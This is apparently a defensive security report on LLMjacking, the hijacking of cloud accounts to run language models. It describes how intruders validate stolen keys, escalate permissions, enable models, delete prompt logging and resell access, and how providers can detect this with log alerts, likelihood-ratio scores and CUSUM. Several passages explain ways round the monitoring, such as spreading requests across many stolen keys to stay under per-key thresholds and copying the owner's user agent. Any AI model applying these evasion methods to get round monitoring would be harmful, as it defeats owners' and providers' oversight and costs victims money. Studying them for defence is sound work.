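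Security companies use such logs to reconstruct LLMjacking, the use of someone else's credentials or cloud account to run language models at that person's expense. Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. The case it described then is now dated, because the intruders wanted Claude 2 and 3 and used only models the owner had already enabled, but later intruders kept many of their methods.

Three accounts from 2026 describe the rest of the abuse. CrowdStrike, which sells monitoring software, followed an intrusion in May. In September, the security company Fortinet published a case that began with an administrator's leaked key. Ahmed (2026) also covered that case in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the broadest account, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), in November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.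 It draws on several intrusions that Mandiant handled that year.

### From a test to a flood of requests

The intruders in Sysdig's first case took AWS credentials from a web server with a flaw that had been public for three years. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. On Bedrock, it asked Claude for a reply of minus one token. AWS rejects this invalid request with an "access denied" error if the key has no permission to use the model, and with an out-of-range error if it does. The intruders could therefore check whether a key worked without running the model or adding to the bill.

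A group in Google's report used a simpler test, a request for a one-token reply. Such a request uses hardly any resources and causes no visible jump in activity, according to Antipov (2026) in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60*. The victim's detection tools missed these tests, according to David (2026) in *LLMjacking*. Sysdig had published an alert for the error that the older test produces, but a one-token request succeeds, so it produces no error. Some ordinary programs also send one-token requests, for example to get a yes or a no.

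Once a key works, the intruder has to find out what else it allows. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes this step in CrowdStrike's case. With a long-term access key, the intruder looked over the account and tested its permissions. The platform at first refused access to the AI models, so the intruder obtained temporary credentials and raised the identity's permissions. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the intruder ended up with administrator rights.

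Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, a repost of Fortinet's analysis, describes an intruder who could skip this step because the leaked key already belonged to an administrator. Some of the intruders in Google's report started with less access. They took over service accounts, which are identities for programs, and used those accounts' right to issue tokens to get temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) also lists searches through code, access logs and databases for more passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites an attack in November 2025 in which someone used language models to automate the work and went from leaked AWS credentials to full administrator access in under ten minutes.

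Cloud accounts have often come with AI models switched off. In 2024 a customer had to request each one, sometimes by filling out a short form, which Sysdig called more of a speed bump than a barrier. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published four months after the first report, confirmed this by reporting that intruders had begun to switch on models themselves. CrowdStrike's intruder filed the form through the administrator's web console. Fortinet's intruder went through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other companies' products, and accepted an agreement for the models in the victim's name. In several of Mandiant's cases, described in Sugue (2026), *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, the victim had never activated the AI service, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large bill for it.

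Many intruders also want to know whether the owner has turned on logging of prompts and replies. The intruders in the first Sysdig case queried this setting. Their traffic bore the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source relay program that rejects any AWS key with prompt logging turned on. By September 2024, Sysdig was seeing intruders delete the logging configuration instead of avoiding such accounts. Deleting it hides the content of later requests, but the activity log still records the deletion and the requests themselves. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, warns that a thief with a privileged developer's account can also remove spending limits and usage alerts.

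Once the traffic started in CrowdStrike's case, nearly 200,000 requests arrived in the first two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the platform began to throttle them. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions. CrowdStrike concluded that many came from customers whose requests a reseller was routing through the account. Small requests in between only checked whether the service was still available, which tells a relay operator when to move customers to another account. AWS sets separate quotas for each region, so an intruder who spreads requests over four regions can send about four times as many.

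Intruders also create their own credentials, at different points in the attack. The intruder in Fortinet's case made a new user before subscribing to any model. UNC6993, a group in Google's report, tried to generate more API keys after it had access to a model. Another intruder in that report created service accounts, sent traffic through them and then deleted them to get around rate limits, a technique Google calls "burn and rotate". This intruder also kept checking the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed, according to a quote in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Red Sky Alliance describes creating a special long-term key for Bedrock as a typical extra step in such attacks, but Fortinet did not report this in its own case.

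### Which records give a warning in time

The table uses AWS's names for the log entries because Sysdig and Fortinet published theirs. Other clouds record similar events under other names.

| Stage | Record it leaves | Alert it could trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Test the credential | A model call (InvokeModel) with a validation error, or a one-token reply in the prompt log if that is on | Such errors or replies for an identity that has never used a model |
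| List permissions and models | ListFoundationModels and GetFoundationModelAvailability, often among access-denied errors | A listing of models followed by a model call with the same long-term key |
| Raise permissions | New temporary credentials; changes to an identity's permissions | An ordinary identity gains administrator rights |
| Switch on models or file the form | PutFoundationModelEntitlement, PutUseCaseForModelAccess, or a Marketplace agreement | Any activation that matches no approved project |
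| Check or delete prompt logging | GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration or DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration | Any deletion; a check by an identity that does not manage logging |
| Send traffic | InvokeModel or Converse calls, throttling errors, rising charges | A jump in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, spending above a cap |
| Create further credentials | New users and keys, or service accounts that soon disappear | A new identity that calls a model shortly after its creation |

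An alert on the traffic will often come too late. Elastic, which sells log-analysis software, offers a ready-made rule for the second row. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* sets the rule to run every ten minutes and search the preceding half hour. That is frequent for log monitoring, but CrowdStrike's burst could have happened five times between runs. The earlier rows give more time to respond, if somebody acts on them.

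A rule also has to cover every name a model call can have in the log. AWS introduced Converse, a second way to send requests to a model, and intruders were using it within 30 days. Sysdig found that these requests were not logged as InvokeModel, so an alert written for that name would have missed them.

The activation of a model looks like the best moment to catch an intruder, but recommendations differ on when to act on it. According to Sugue, Google's report recommends treating any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical security incident. Fortinet's analysis recommends acting on the first use of Bedrock in an account only if there is a second sign, such as a new identity, an unfamiliar network address or a run of access-denied errors. The two recommendations agree if the company knows which activations it has authorized. If the security staff don't know, as may happen in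 a large firm where any team can start an AI project, Fortinet's advice is more practical.

A company can also block access to models at the organisation level, above any single account. Wiz describes an intruder who used stolen keys in several AWS environments in November 2024, gained high privileges and repeatedly tried to call models on Bedrock. Every attempt failed because the victims had organisation-wide policies that forbade these calls. Such policies apply even to an account's administrators, so the intruder's high privileges did not help.

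Misuse of a gated model may leave fewer of these records. An intruder in an ordinary customer's account can fill out Bedrock's form about intended use, but can't obtain a model like Claude Mythos Preview that way, because the developer decides on approval outside the account. In an approved organisation's account, however, the model would already be switched on. There would be no activation to notice, and perhaps no flood of requests if the intruder wanted only a few answers. The remaining evidence would be the test, the listing of permissions, any change to the logging and any new credential. An approved organisation therefore has more reason than most to set alerts on those four, even though each looks minor on its own.

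### What the victim pays and what the thief earns

The best-known cost figure in this field, $46,080 a day, is a worst-case estimate that Sysdig calculated in 2024. Sysdig assumed that an intruder would use the full quota for Claude 2 on Bedrock, 500,000 tokens a minute, in four regions all day, at an average price of 1.6 cents per thousand tokens. It later raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Vendors still cite these worst cases as the victim's exposure, as Fortinet did in 2026.

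Google has since reported charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). TechRadar's statement that costs can reach six digits "in six minutes" goes beyond any figure it quotes from Google.

In one of Google's cases, an intruder used stolen credentials to make more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, leaving one company with nearly $1 million in costs. Google linked the intruder to Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) puts the price of a legitimate plan at $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys, partly because its price could hardly pay for the usage.

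The million dollars probably built up over more than eight hours, although press accounts tend to put the two figures in the same sentence, as if one had produced the other. A million dollars in eight hours would average about $2 per request, which is possible for requests with very long inputs but high for ordinary ones. Google would also have had a daily figure far above the "$100,000" it gave.

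Such traffic grows so large because the seller charges for subscriptions while a stranger pays for the usage. The seller has no need to limit usage, so he can promise unlimited use and profit from every subscription. The victim's loss is therefore a poor guide to the thief's income. A million dollars equals more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60, and Jet Night may have had far fewer customers than that. There is also no reason to expect thieves to stop when a bill gets large. The intruder who kept checking the billing page may have been trying to judge how soon the owner would notice.

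Google also reports that those who break into accounts and those who sell the access are increasingly different groups. It calls the sellers' relays "LLM Mixers", and in one investigation it saw two groups working together. An investigator may therefore find a careful test from one network and later heavy traffic from another with different software, which can look like separate incidents. The keys stolen in CyberDesserts' test changed hands in the same way.

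### What mining and the Snowflake thefts taught

Criminals were hijacking cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency long before cloud platforms sold access to language models. They ran calculations that earn digital coins, and the account owners paid for the computers. The defences that companies learned from these attacks still apply, as do those they learned from a wave of data thefts in 2024.

In that wave, a criminal group logged in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that hosts databases in the cloud, and copied data to extort the owners. Snowflake and Mandiant warned about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The group used passwords that malware had stolen from customers' and contractors' computers, in some cases as early as 2020, and the affected accounts did not require a second factor such as a code from a phone. Mandiant found no break-in at Snowflake itself. Such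 thefts continued after 2024, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders copying data from Snowflake databases straight into their own AWS storage in the second half of 2025.

Old credentials are the clearest common factor. Google Cloud describes an intruder who entered a victim's account in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password-management company. The key in Fortinet's case also had no expiry date, and everything the intruder did depended on it. In all of these cases, replacing credentials regularly would have made the stolen ones useless, perhaps before anybody used them.

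Snowflake's customers could have stopped most of the thefts by requiring a second factor at login, but that lesson carries over only in part. A long-term access key normally works without a second factor, because a program can't type in a code from a phone. The Hacker News reports that intruders who had obtained employees' cloud credentials used them to create new access keys for this reason. UNC6993 also got around the login by setting up a page that posed as a portal for a group of AI users and persuading visitors to paste in the session token from their real account.

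Late billing alerts are an old problem that has become more expensive. Unit 42 explains that many AI providers don't limit usage and add it up only once per billing cycle, so the owner may not learn of a theft until the charges are already huge. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month. Someone stole its Google Cloud key and ran up more than $82,000 on Gemini models in 48 hours. At a steady pace, the thief would have spent the team's usual monthly budget in a little over six minutes. An automatic cap at twice that budget would have limited the loss to a few hundred dollars, if Google's billing data had kept up with the usage. An email alert would have helped less, because someone has to read it and a theft can start outside working hours.

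In KPMG's other example, a mobile-app developer who normally spent five to seven cents a day on a model suddenly paid more than $120. The developer noticed quickly and found that the key was stored in the app. A customer with small, steady spending can detect misuse that would go unnoticed in the accounts of a heavy user like METR, which overlooked nearly $30,000 a day.

The first real difference from mining is how fast the charges grow. According to Google's report, mining drains an account gradually, while model charges jump within hours. A miner has to start computers in the victim's account and keep them running, and the number of computers limits the cost. Someone who hijacks model access doesn't have to keep any machines running, because the cloud provider supplies the computing power for the requests, up to the quota. In one mining case from CrowdStrike's report, an intruder mined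 about $41,000 worth of the currency Monero at a US technology company and changed the machines' settings so that the victim could not easily reclaim them. That figure is the value of the coins, not the victim's bill, so it can't be compared directly with Google's $1 million. Break-ins for mining can be just as quick as those for model access. Google Cloud saw intruders install miners about 48 hours after a software flaw was announced.

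The second difference from cryptocurrency mining is that a relay resells access to people who may have no other way to get it. Sysdig found that one user of a stolen AWS account was working on a student project at a Russian university, at a time when American companies had restricted their services in Russia. The student seems to have reached Claude through a bot outside the country. When a model is closed to certain countries or users, resale matters more than the bill, because one hijacked account can open the model to everyone the rules were meant to exclude.

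Finally, a stolen model account can do harm in the owner's name, because, unlike cryptomining, it can send third parties content that the owner would be ashamed of. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes an experiment in which the security company Permiso left access to a decoy AWS account for thieves to find. The thieves used it to run jailbroken chatbots for sexual role-play. An intruder's traffic can also use up the quota, which may keep the owner from using the models for legitimate work.

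The Snowflake thefts did a different kind of damage, harming the people whose data the criminals took. Some LLMjackers have little interest in the victim's data, but the intruders in the Google case searched private code and databases, created hidden accounts and left themselves ways back in. A victim who treats a strange AI bill as a billing dispute could therefore miss a much wider intrusion.

### Whose intrusions become public

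These cases come from companies that sell protection against such intrusions. Sysdig published log entries specific enough for other researchers to check against their own, and several competing companies describe the same steps, so the companies' sales interest is no reason to think they invented the cases. But they choose which cases to publish, and a high request rate or a large bill makes a better story than an intruder who gave up. CrowdStrike (2026), in a public summary that ends with an offer of a free trial, says that its case had a "large-scale financial and operational impact". Shivam notes that the full report gives no final bill.

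Incident responders also see only the victims who notice something and call for help. A million-dollar bill will prompt a company to call, but an intruder who sends forty requests a day to a restricted model may go unnoticed. The known cases are therefore likely to overstate the volume of a typical theft and to provide the least evidence about low-volume theft, which matters most for gated models. None of the four main accounts describes an intruder seeking a model with restricted access.

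Two sets of figures in Google Cloud's report, both for the second half of 2025, show how the selection of cases affects the results. In intrusions on Google's own cloud, intruders got in through flaws in customers' software in 44.5% of cases and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2%. In the cases that Mandiant handled across all major clouds and online services, they exploited identity problems in 83% and software vulnerabilities in only 2%. The categories aren't quite the same, but the two sets lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of weakness intruders exploit more often. Google Cloud warns that the first set covers a subset of the activity it observed.

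Sysdig's evidence on what intruders do with their access has a similar bias. About 95% of the prompts it examined in 2024 were role-play, much of it sexual, but it could read them only because those intruders had not checked whether prompt logging was on. More careful intruders avoided accounts with logging on or deleted the logs, so there is no way to know whether they also wanted role-play.

Growth figures need the same caution. CrowdStrike reported that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques it observed over a year, but that doesn't show how many victims there were. It also began counting automated attacks in 2026, so its totals can't be compared with those of previous years. Because the reporting companies rarely name victims, outsiders can't tell whether the loss of nearly $1 million that Unit 42 describes and the one in Google's report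 happened to the same company.

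## How can usage records show that a credential is in the wrong hands?

When a thief uses someone else's key, the usage records list the thief's requests and the owner's under the same name. Usage anomaly detection is an attempt to tell them apart by flagging activity that is unusual for an account or for customers in general. The difficulty depends largely on how much traffic the thief adds.

In the CrowdStrike case that Shivam describes, requests arrived at about 1,700 a second. The intruder behind the million-dollar bill in Tredger's article averaged about 17 a second, or about 62,000 an hour. Either rate would stand out in a small firm's account, but a consumer app with millions of users might reach the lower one through ordinary use.

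Other thieves are harder to notice. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for their own work for about three weeks. Anthropic reports that they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. It doesn't say how many requests they sent. A few criminals running AI agents could easily send thousands of requests a day, but a large customer like METR could overlook that many.

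### Signals and how they mislead

The network address is usually the first thing an investigator checks. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a case from the security company Darktrace in which an AWS account that had worked mostly from Amazon's own addresses sent a command from Vietnam. The command was a check of the account's email sending limit, which the account had not run for at least three months. The same long-term key also produced failed attempts to list and run models on Bedrock, and then someone tried to create a new user. The address alone would have been weak evidence. Elastic's *Unusual City For a GCP Event* (2025), a ready-made alert for Google's cloud, rates an unfamiliar city "low" severity because an employee fixing a problem by hand can also trigger it.

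A familiar IP address is weak evidence that the rightful user is connecting. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports an intrusion in which the attackers' traffic came from the victim's own addresses and so looked legitimate. Many customers run their programs on rented cloud servers, and renting a server in the same region is easier for a thief than imitating someone's home connection.

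Client software is easier to fake. Each program sends a user agent, a short text that names the program and its version. A switch from one programming library to another may mean that a stranger has the key. But an ordinary software update also changes the text, and a thief who knows what software the owner uses can send the same text.

When a business has regular hours, a change in the time of day its key is used can suggest theft. tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, describes a shift from busy days and quiet nights to steady use around the clock as the "textbook signature" of LLMjacking. This is plausible because resold access has customers in many time zones, but a firm that opens an office abroad or starts a nightly batch job produces the same change. A lone thief in the owner's time zone may not produce it.

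A change in the request rate is the sign of misuse that eventually shows up in the bill. It also has more innocent causes than any other sign. For example, a product may have launched, or someone may have left a test running.

The choice of model can reveal someone exploring the account. Google's cloud security service has alerts for when an identity performs new kinds of AI administration, and Google Cloud's *Persistence* counts activity as new if the identity has never done it, or not for a while. Google Cloud also offers alerts for when a dormant service account starts using AI services and for use from a new region. However, developers release models so often that honest customers try an unfamiliar one every few months.

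The lengths of prompts and answers show what kind of work a key is used for, even if nobody reads the text. A program that summarises contracts sends long prompts and receives short answers, while a role-play chatbot does nearly the opposite. If many customers share a stolen key through a relay, the lengths will vary widely, as they did in CrowdStrike's case. But a customer who adds a chatbot to a contract tool would cause the same change, and a general-purpose assistant has varied lengths from the start.

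The subject of the requests can be the clearest sign that a credential is in the wrong hands. A bakery, for example, has no reason to write hacking tools. But checking the subject requires a person or program to read the prompts, which conflicts with some customers' privacy terms. It also doesn't help when the thief and the owner do similar work. A thief using a vetted security company's credential to ask about software flaws would look like the company's staff, who ask about them every day. The Mythos group avoided asking about software flaws and built websites instead.

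### A score for combining them

Banks, social networks and other online services faced this problem with stolen passwords long before AI model keys were stolen. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) was the first public evaluation of a system that scores a login after the user has typed the correct password. The score is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the login's features if an attacker is logging in, divided by the probability of seeing them if the rightful user is. The service challenges or blocks logins that score above a threshold. If both probabilities were known exactly, no other test of the same features could catch more attackers without wrongly flagging more legitimate users.

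In practice nobody has enough examples of attacks on each user to measure the top half of the ratio, so Freeman and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions. They treated the features as independent of one another, and they assumed that an attacker's address and software don't depend on which user is the victim. The score then becomes a product:

score = ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × … × P(user | attack) / P(user | legitimate)

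ratio for feature k = P(attack | xₖ) × P(xₖ) / P(xₖ | user)

Here xₖ is the value of a feature, such as a particular network address. P(xₖ) is how often that value occurs among all users, and P(xₖ | user) is how often it occurs in this user's legitimate history. P(attack | xₖ) is the value's reputation, or how likely traffic with that value is to be abusive. The last term raises the score for users whose share of attacks is larger than their share of logins.

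Suppose a model provider scores a request on a firm's key by network and client software. The provider has no data on attacks, so it leaves out the reputations and the last term. The network accounts for 1% of all customers' requests but, by the provider's estimate, only 0.01% of the firm's, a ratio of 100. The client software accounts for 30% of all requests and 60% of the firm's, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the ratios gives a score of 50, so the request is half as suspicious as it would be if scored on the network alone.

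When theft is rare, even a request with a score of 50 probably came from the owner. If one request in a thousand comes from a thief, the odds that a given request is a thief's are 1 to 999 before the provider looks at its features. A score of 50 raises those odds to 50 to 999, which still leaves about a 95% chance that the request is the owner's.

The 0.01% had to be estimated because the firm had never used the network, so its raw frequency was zero. Dividing by zero would make every new address infinitely suspicious, so Freeman and colleagues reserved some probability for values they hadn't yet seen. If a user has logged in from nine different addresses and the system allows for three more, each known address gets a probability of 1/12, and so does an unknown one. They refined this by also considering the address's organisation, wider network and country, so that a new address on a familiar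 network raises less suspicion than one in a new country.

This detail greatly affected the results. Their first version treated a login from a completely new country as only half as likely as one from a known address on the user's most common network. That version's best combination of address and user agent caught 43% of attacks while flagging 10% of legitimate logins. After they made new countries much less probable, it caught 88%.

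### What happened with real logins

Freeman and colleagues built each user's history from LinkedIn logins in the second half of 2014 and tested the score on logins from the first half of 2015. They had about 300,000 legitimate logins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed were compromised. Two of the researchers worked at LinkedIn.

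A simple rule that flagged any login from a new country would have stopped 99% of the botnet's attempts but only 6.7% of the compromised accounts, while flagging 3.7% of legitimate logins. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the score caught 95% of the botnet and 77% of the compromised accounts. The comparison somewhat overstates the score's advantage, because LinkedIn was already checking countries. The compromised accounts in the data had already passed that check, so the country rule was bound to do badly on them.

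Neither feature worked well alone. With the best settings and the same 10% allowance, the address caught 44% of all attacks and the user agent caught 47%. Together they caught 75%, or 89% when the researchers used known attacks to weight the features.

The researchers also simulated attackers with different knowledge. A crude script on a hosting company's servers was easy to detect, and so was an attacker who used addresses in the victim's country but the wrong software. An attacker who copied the victim's exact user agent and used an address in the same country got past the system 26% of the time, and 81% of the time when the researchers removed the reputation data. A thief who copies the owner's client and rents a server with a clean record would therefore be hard to catch with this method.

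In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) later tested the same score on a much larger service. They applied it to 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, between February 2020 and February 2021. About 97% of the attacks they identified came from a different country than the victim, so even a crude system would have stopped most of them.

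The harder cases were 87 logins that Telenor's security team had identified as real account takeovers. Wiefling and colleagues replayed them and counted how often the system would have asked honest users to prove their identity again. For a typical user with twelve past logins, catching 68 of the 87 meant an extra check at every sixth login. Catching 72 meant a check more often than every second login, and catching 78 meant a check every time. The system could catch the last ten of those 78 only by flagging nearly everyone, because they looked so much like the owners' own logins.

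The system needed only eight past logins to stop 99.5% of simulated attackers who knew the victim's location, device and browser, while checking a typical user less than half the time. People who logged in rarely faced more checks, because their devices and addresses had often changed since the last visit. When the system was set to stop 99% of these attackers, it checked daily users at about every fourth login and those who logged in weekly or less at almost every login.

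Wiefling and colleagues also tried standard machine-learning methods for finding outliers. The average user had only about four past logins, so most of these methods treated almost any change as high risk. They were also slow. One took 2.5 seconds per login, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the likelihood ratio.

The two studies differ on how much records of past attacks help. LinkedIn's reputation scores greatly improved detection of the attacker who imitated the victim, while Wiefling and colleagues concluded that services should use attack data with caution or not at all. This may be because LinkedIn had an internal system for rating addresses and software by past abuse, whereas the Telenor study counted failed logins, some of which come from honest people mistyping their passwords.

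These results don't transfer directly to model keys. A program that calls a model usually runs on a few servers with one version of one library, so its features vary less than a person's, and a change should be stronger evidence that someone else is using the key. But a login system can follow up a doubtful score by sending a code to the user's phone, and a program can't respond to that kind of check. The provider must either let the request through or refuse it, which may break the customer's product. A 10% false-positive rate, which only irritates people at a login page, would therefore be too high for model keys.

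A busy key makes thousands of requests, so the provider can wait for more evidence. But a thousand requests from one new server should count as one piece of evidence, because they reflect a single change of address. If the provider multiplied by the network ratio once for each request, it would be practically certain of a theft whenever a customer moved to a new cloud company.

### Why most alarms are false

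Suppose a provider has issued one million keys, and thieves have 1,000 of them. The provider's detector catches 95% of the stolen keys and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 stolen keys and 9,990 keys that were not stolen, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

Honest keys outnumber stolen ones by 999 to 1, so even a good detector with a small error rate on honest keys raises more false alarms than true ones. For at least half the alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than 950 of the 999,000 honest keys, a false-positive rate of about 0.095%.

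| False-positive rate | Stolen keys flagged | Honest keys flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.095% | 950 | 949 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

The first row has the false-positive rate that Freeman and colleagues used for comparison and called arbitrary. Reaching the third row requires cutting that rate a hundredfold while still catching as many thieves. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more thieves, starting with those who imitate their victims.

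The figures also depend on how often the detector makes a decision. If it checks every key once and wrongly flags 1%, staff have 9,990 false alarms to clear. If it checks every key daily with the same error rate, they have about that many each day, while the number of stolen keys hardly grows.

Providers can make a larger share of alarms correct by checking each one with a second test. If the second test flagged 90% of the stolen keys and only 5% of the honest ones, 855 stolen and about 500 honest keys would remain, and 63% of the alarms would be correct. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A customer who moves to another cloud company may change address, client software and working pattern on the same day, and both tests would then flag the customer's key. A record from outside the usage log, such as the customer's notice of a planned move, is more useful than another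 signal from the same log.

False alarms are easier to handle for gated models because so few people are allowed to use them. With 500 credentials and a 1% false-positive rate, the provider would have about five false alarms per round and could phone every customer concerned. It could even accept a 5% rate, which would mean about 25 false alarms. The share of correct alarms might still be tiny, but finding one intruder in a restricted model is worth 25 phone calls.

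### Detecting a change in the request rate

A simple alarm compares each hour's requests with a fixed limit. It works for a flood of requests like the one in CrowdStrike's case but can miss a thief who adds a few requests every hour. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detects this by adding up small excesses over the expected level as they occur.

The provider first works out the key's normal average, m, and chooses an allowance, k, for ordinary variation. After each hour with x requests, it updates a running total S:

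new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + x − m − k)

It raises an alarm when the total, S, exceeds a chosen level, h. In a normal hour the allowance, k, makes the added amount negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. When the rate rises by more than the allowance, the total climbs. A common choice for k is half the increase one wants to detect.

A key might average 100 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of hours fall between 80 and 120. The provider sets k at 10 and the alarm level, h, at 100. If a thief adds 20 requests an hour, the total grows by about 10 an hour and reaches the alarm level after about ten hours. An alarm triggered only by a single hour above 160 requests would take about 44 hours on average to catch the same thief.

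If the hourly counts are independent and follow a bell curve, a CUSUM with these settings gives about one false alarm per key every 39 days. For a million keys, that means about 25,000 false alarms a day, so the base-rate problem is as severe as in the previous example. The provider can raise h to reduce false alarms, but detecting a thief then takes longer.

A patient thief can stay below the allowance by sending, for example, forty requests a day, which adds fewer than two an hour. The alarm would then come after about 20 days on average, compared with 39 days when there is no thief, so an alarm would be weak evidence that someone had stolen the key.

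tianpan.co recommends running a CUSUM on the rate at which a key consumes tokens, and expects it to catch misuse within the current billing hour. That is realistic for a sudden flood if the provider's records are up to date, but the blog offers no test, and the example shows that a modest theft takes longer. Tokens are probably a better measure than requests, since one request with a huge document can cost more than a hundred short ones.

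Most businesses are busier on Monday morning than on Sunday night, so the provider should compare each hour's usage with the average for the same hour in earlier weeks. The provider also has to update that average as the customer grows, so a thief who starts with a few requests and adds a few more each week can shift the baseline. If the theft began before the provider started keeping records, the baseline included the thief's requests from the beginning.

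### Honest agents

AI agents make this harder because their legitimate use comes in bursts. A programmer may give an agent a task that takes several hours, and the agent may start helpers that work in parallel. The key then goes unused until the next task. The agent's requests also vary in length as it reads files, runs tests and writes code.

Suppose the key in the example belongs to such an agent, which sends 600 requests an hour for four hours and then none for the rest of the day. The average is still 100 an hour, but with the old settings, the first busy hour adds 490 to the total and sets off the alarm. To avoid false alarms on days when the agent works for six hours, the provider would have to raise the alarm level from 100 to about 3,000. If the agent kept to four-hour days, the thief's extra 20 requests an hour would then take most of a week to set off the alarm, instead of ten hours.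 Comparing the same hours in different weeks helps little if the agent starts whenever someone thinks of a task.

Agents weaken the other signals too. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* mentions OpenAI's Dots, agents that run on their own cloud computers and keep working between conversations. For a customer with such an agent, requests from a data centre at three in the morning are normal. An agent may also use several models for one task or get a new network address each time it starts, so a list of familiar models and addresses soon goes out of date.

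The Journal also reports that AI agents set off possible signs of intrusion for CrowdStrike's analysts at 2.5 times the rate humans did. This suggests that analysts have more signals to sort through, but it doesn't show how many came from attackers. The figure also covers activity across customers' systems, not the rate of requests to a model. A provider would need to know how much honest agents' model traffic varies from hour to hour to set k and h sensibly, but there is little public data on this.

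Some agents are easier to monitor because a company can give each one its own key, with its own budget and list of allowed models. An agent that only sorts incoming invoices should then have a fairly predictable usage pattern, even if the company's total use is erratic. The owner can also compare the key's usage with the agent's task log, which requires no statistics. Requests that match no task deserve attention, whatever their rate or time of day. METR eventually noticed its theft in a similar way.

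### A month on stolen keys

The best example of a thief avoiding these methods is GTG-50029, Anthropic's name for the French-speaking hacktivist who rotated among exposed keys to blend in with their owners. For a month in spring 2026, the hacktivist used Claude entirely through stolen API keys to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers.

The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public containers (packaged programs that developers share online) for exposed keys and tested whether the keys worked. A program run by the hacktivist then spread the requests across the working keys.

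Rotation is effective because every detector described so far examines one credential at a time. If someone needs 3,000 requests a day and has 30 keys, each owner's usage rises by only 100 a day, or about four an hour. In the earlier example, that increase is well below the allowance. (The numbers are invented; Anthropic does not say how many keys the hacktivist had or how many requests they served.)

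Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14 of them and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. One political campaign platform lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up people linked to the targeted movement and published it on the dark web. The number of requests on any one key is therefore a poor measure of the harm a thief does with a model.

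Rotating keys probably hid the volume of the hacktivist's requests better than it hid the other signals. It doesn't change the network address. Anthropic published addresses that the hacktivist had used, but does not say whether the model requests came from them. If they did, the same few addresses would have appeared on many unrelated customers' keys, a pattern that a provider can see only by comparing accounts. The subject matter should also have stood out on most of the keys, since few of their owners were likely to be developing attacks on websites. Anthropic does not say which signal exposed the campaign, or why detection took a month.

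### Few public tests on model traffic

Little public research from 2025 or 2026 tests whether these methods can find stolen keys in traffic to language models, and the closest studies address different problems. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) uses language models to look for anomalies in ordinary security logs. It also describes an earlier system, LogRAG, in which a language model rechecks log entries that another detector has flagged. Providers could use that arrangement to reduce false alarms about stolen keys, but success on general security logs doesn't show how well it would work on model requests.

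*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) measures what share of requests to a model look abnormal, such as when someone looks up medical records more than five times a minute. It reports 93% accuracy in recognising certain suspicious requests, and an exponential rise in the probability of a data leak once more than 15% of calls are abnormal. But legitimate users can make abnormal requests too. The accuracy figure is also a poor guide to how useful the alarms would be, because a detector that never raised one would be 99.9% accurate in the example with a million keys.

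The security companies' advice mostly lists signals without error rates. Google, Elastic and CrowdStrike have all seen real intrusions, so there is good reason to think their signals occur, but a customer can't tell from the lists how many false alarms to expect. The login studies have better measurements, but they are older and cover people logging in through web pages.

Model providers have the records to test detection methods properly. They could replay past traffic, as Wiefling and colleagues did with logins, and count how many of the keys that customers later reported stolen each method would have caught. This test would probably still overstate each method's success, because it would treat a stolen key as legitimate if the customer never noticed the theft.

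## How can a provider recognise shared, resold and pooled accounts?

Shared and fake accounts may have no history of legitimate use to compare against. The provider can instead look for signs that too many people are using one account, or for links between accounts that a single operator controls. A relay produces both patterns when its customers take turns on each of its accounts.

### Many people behind one account

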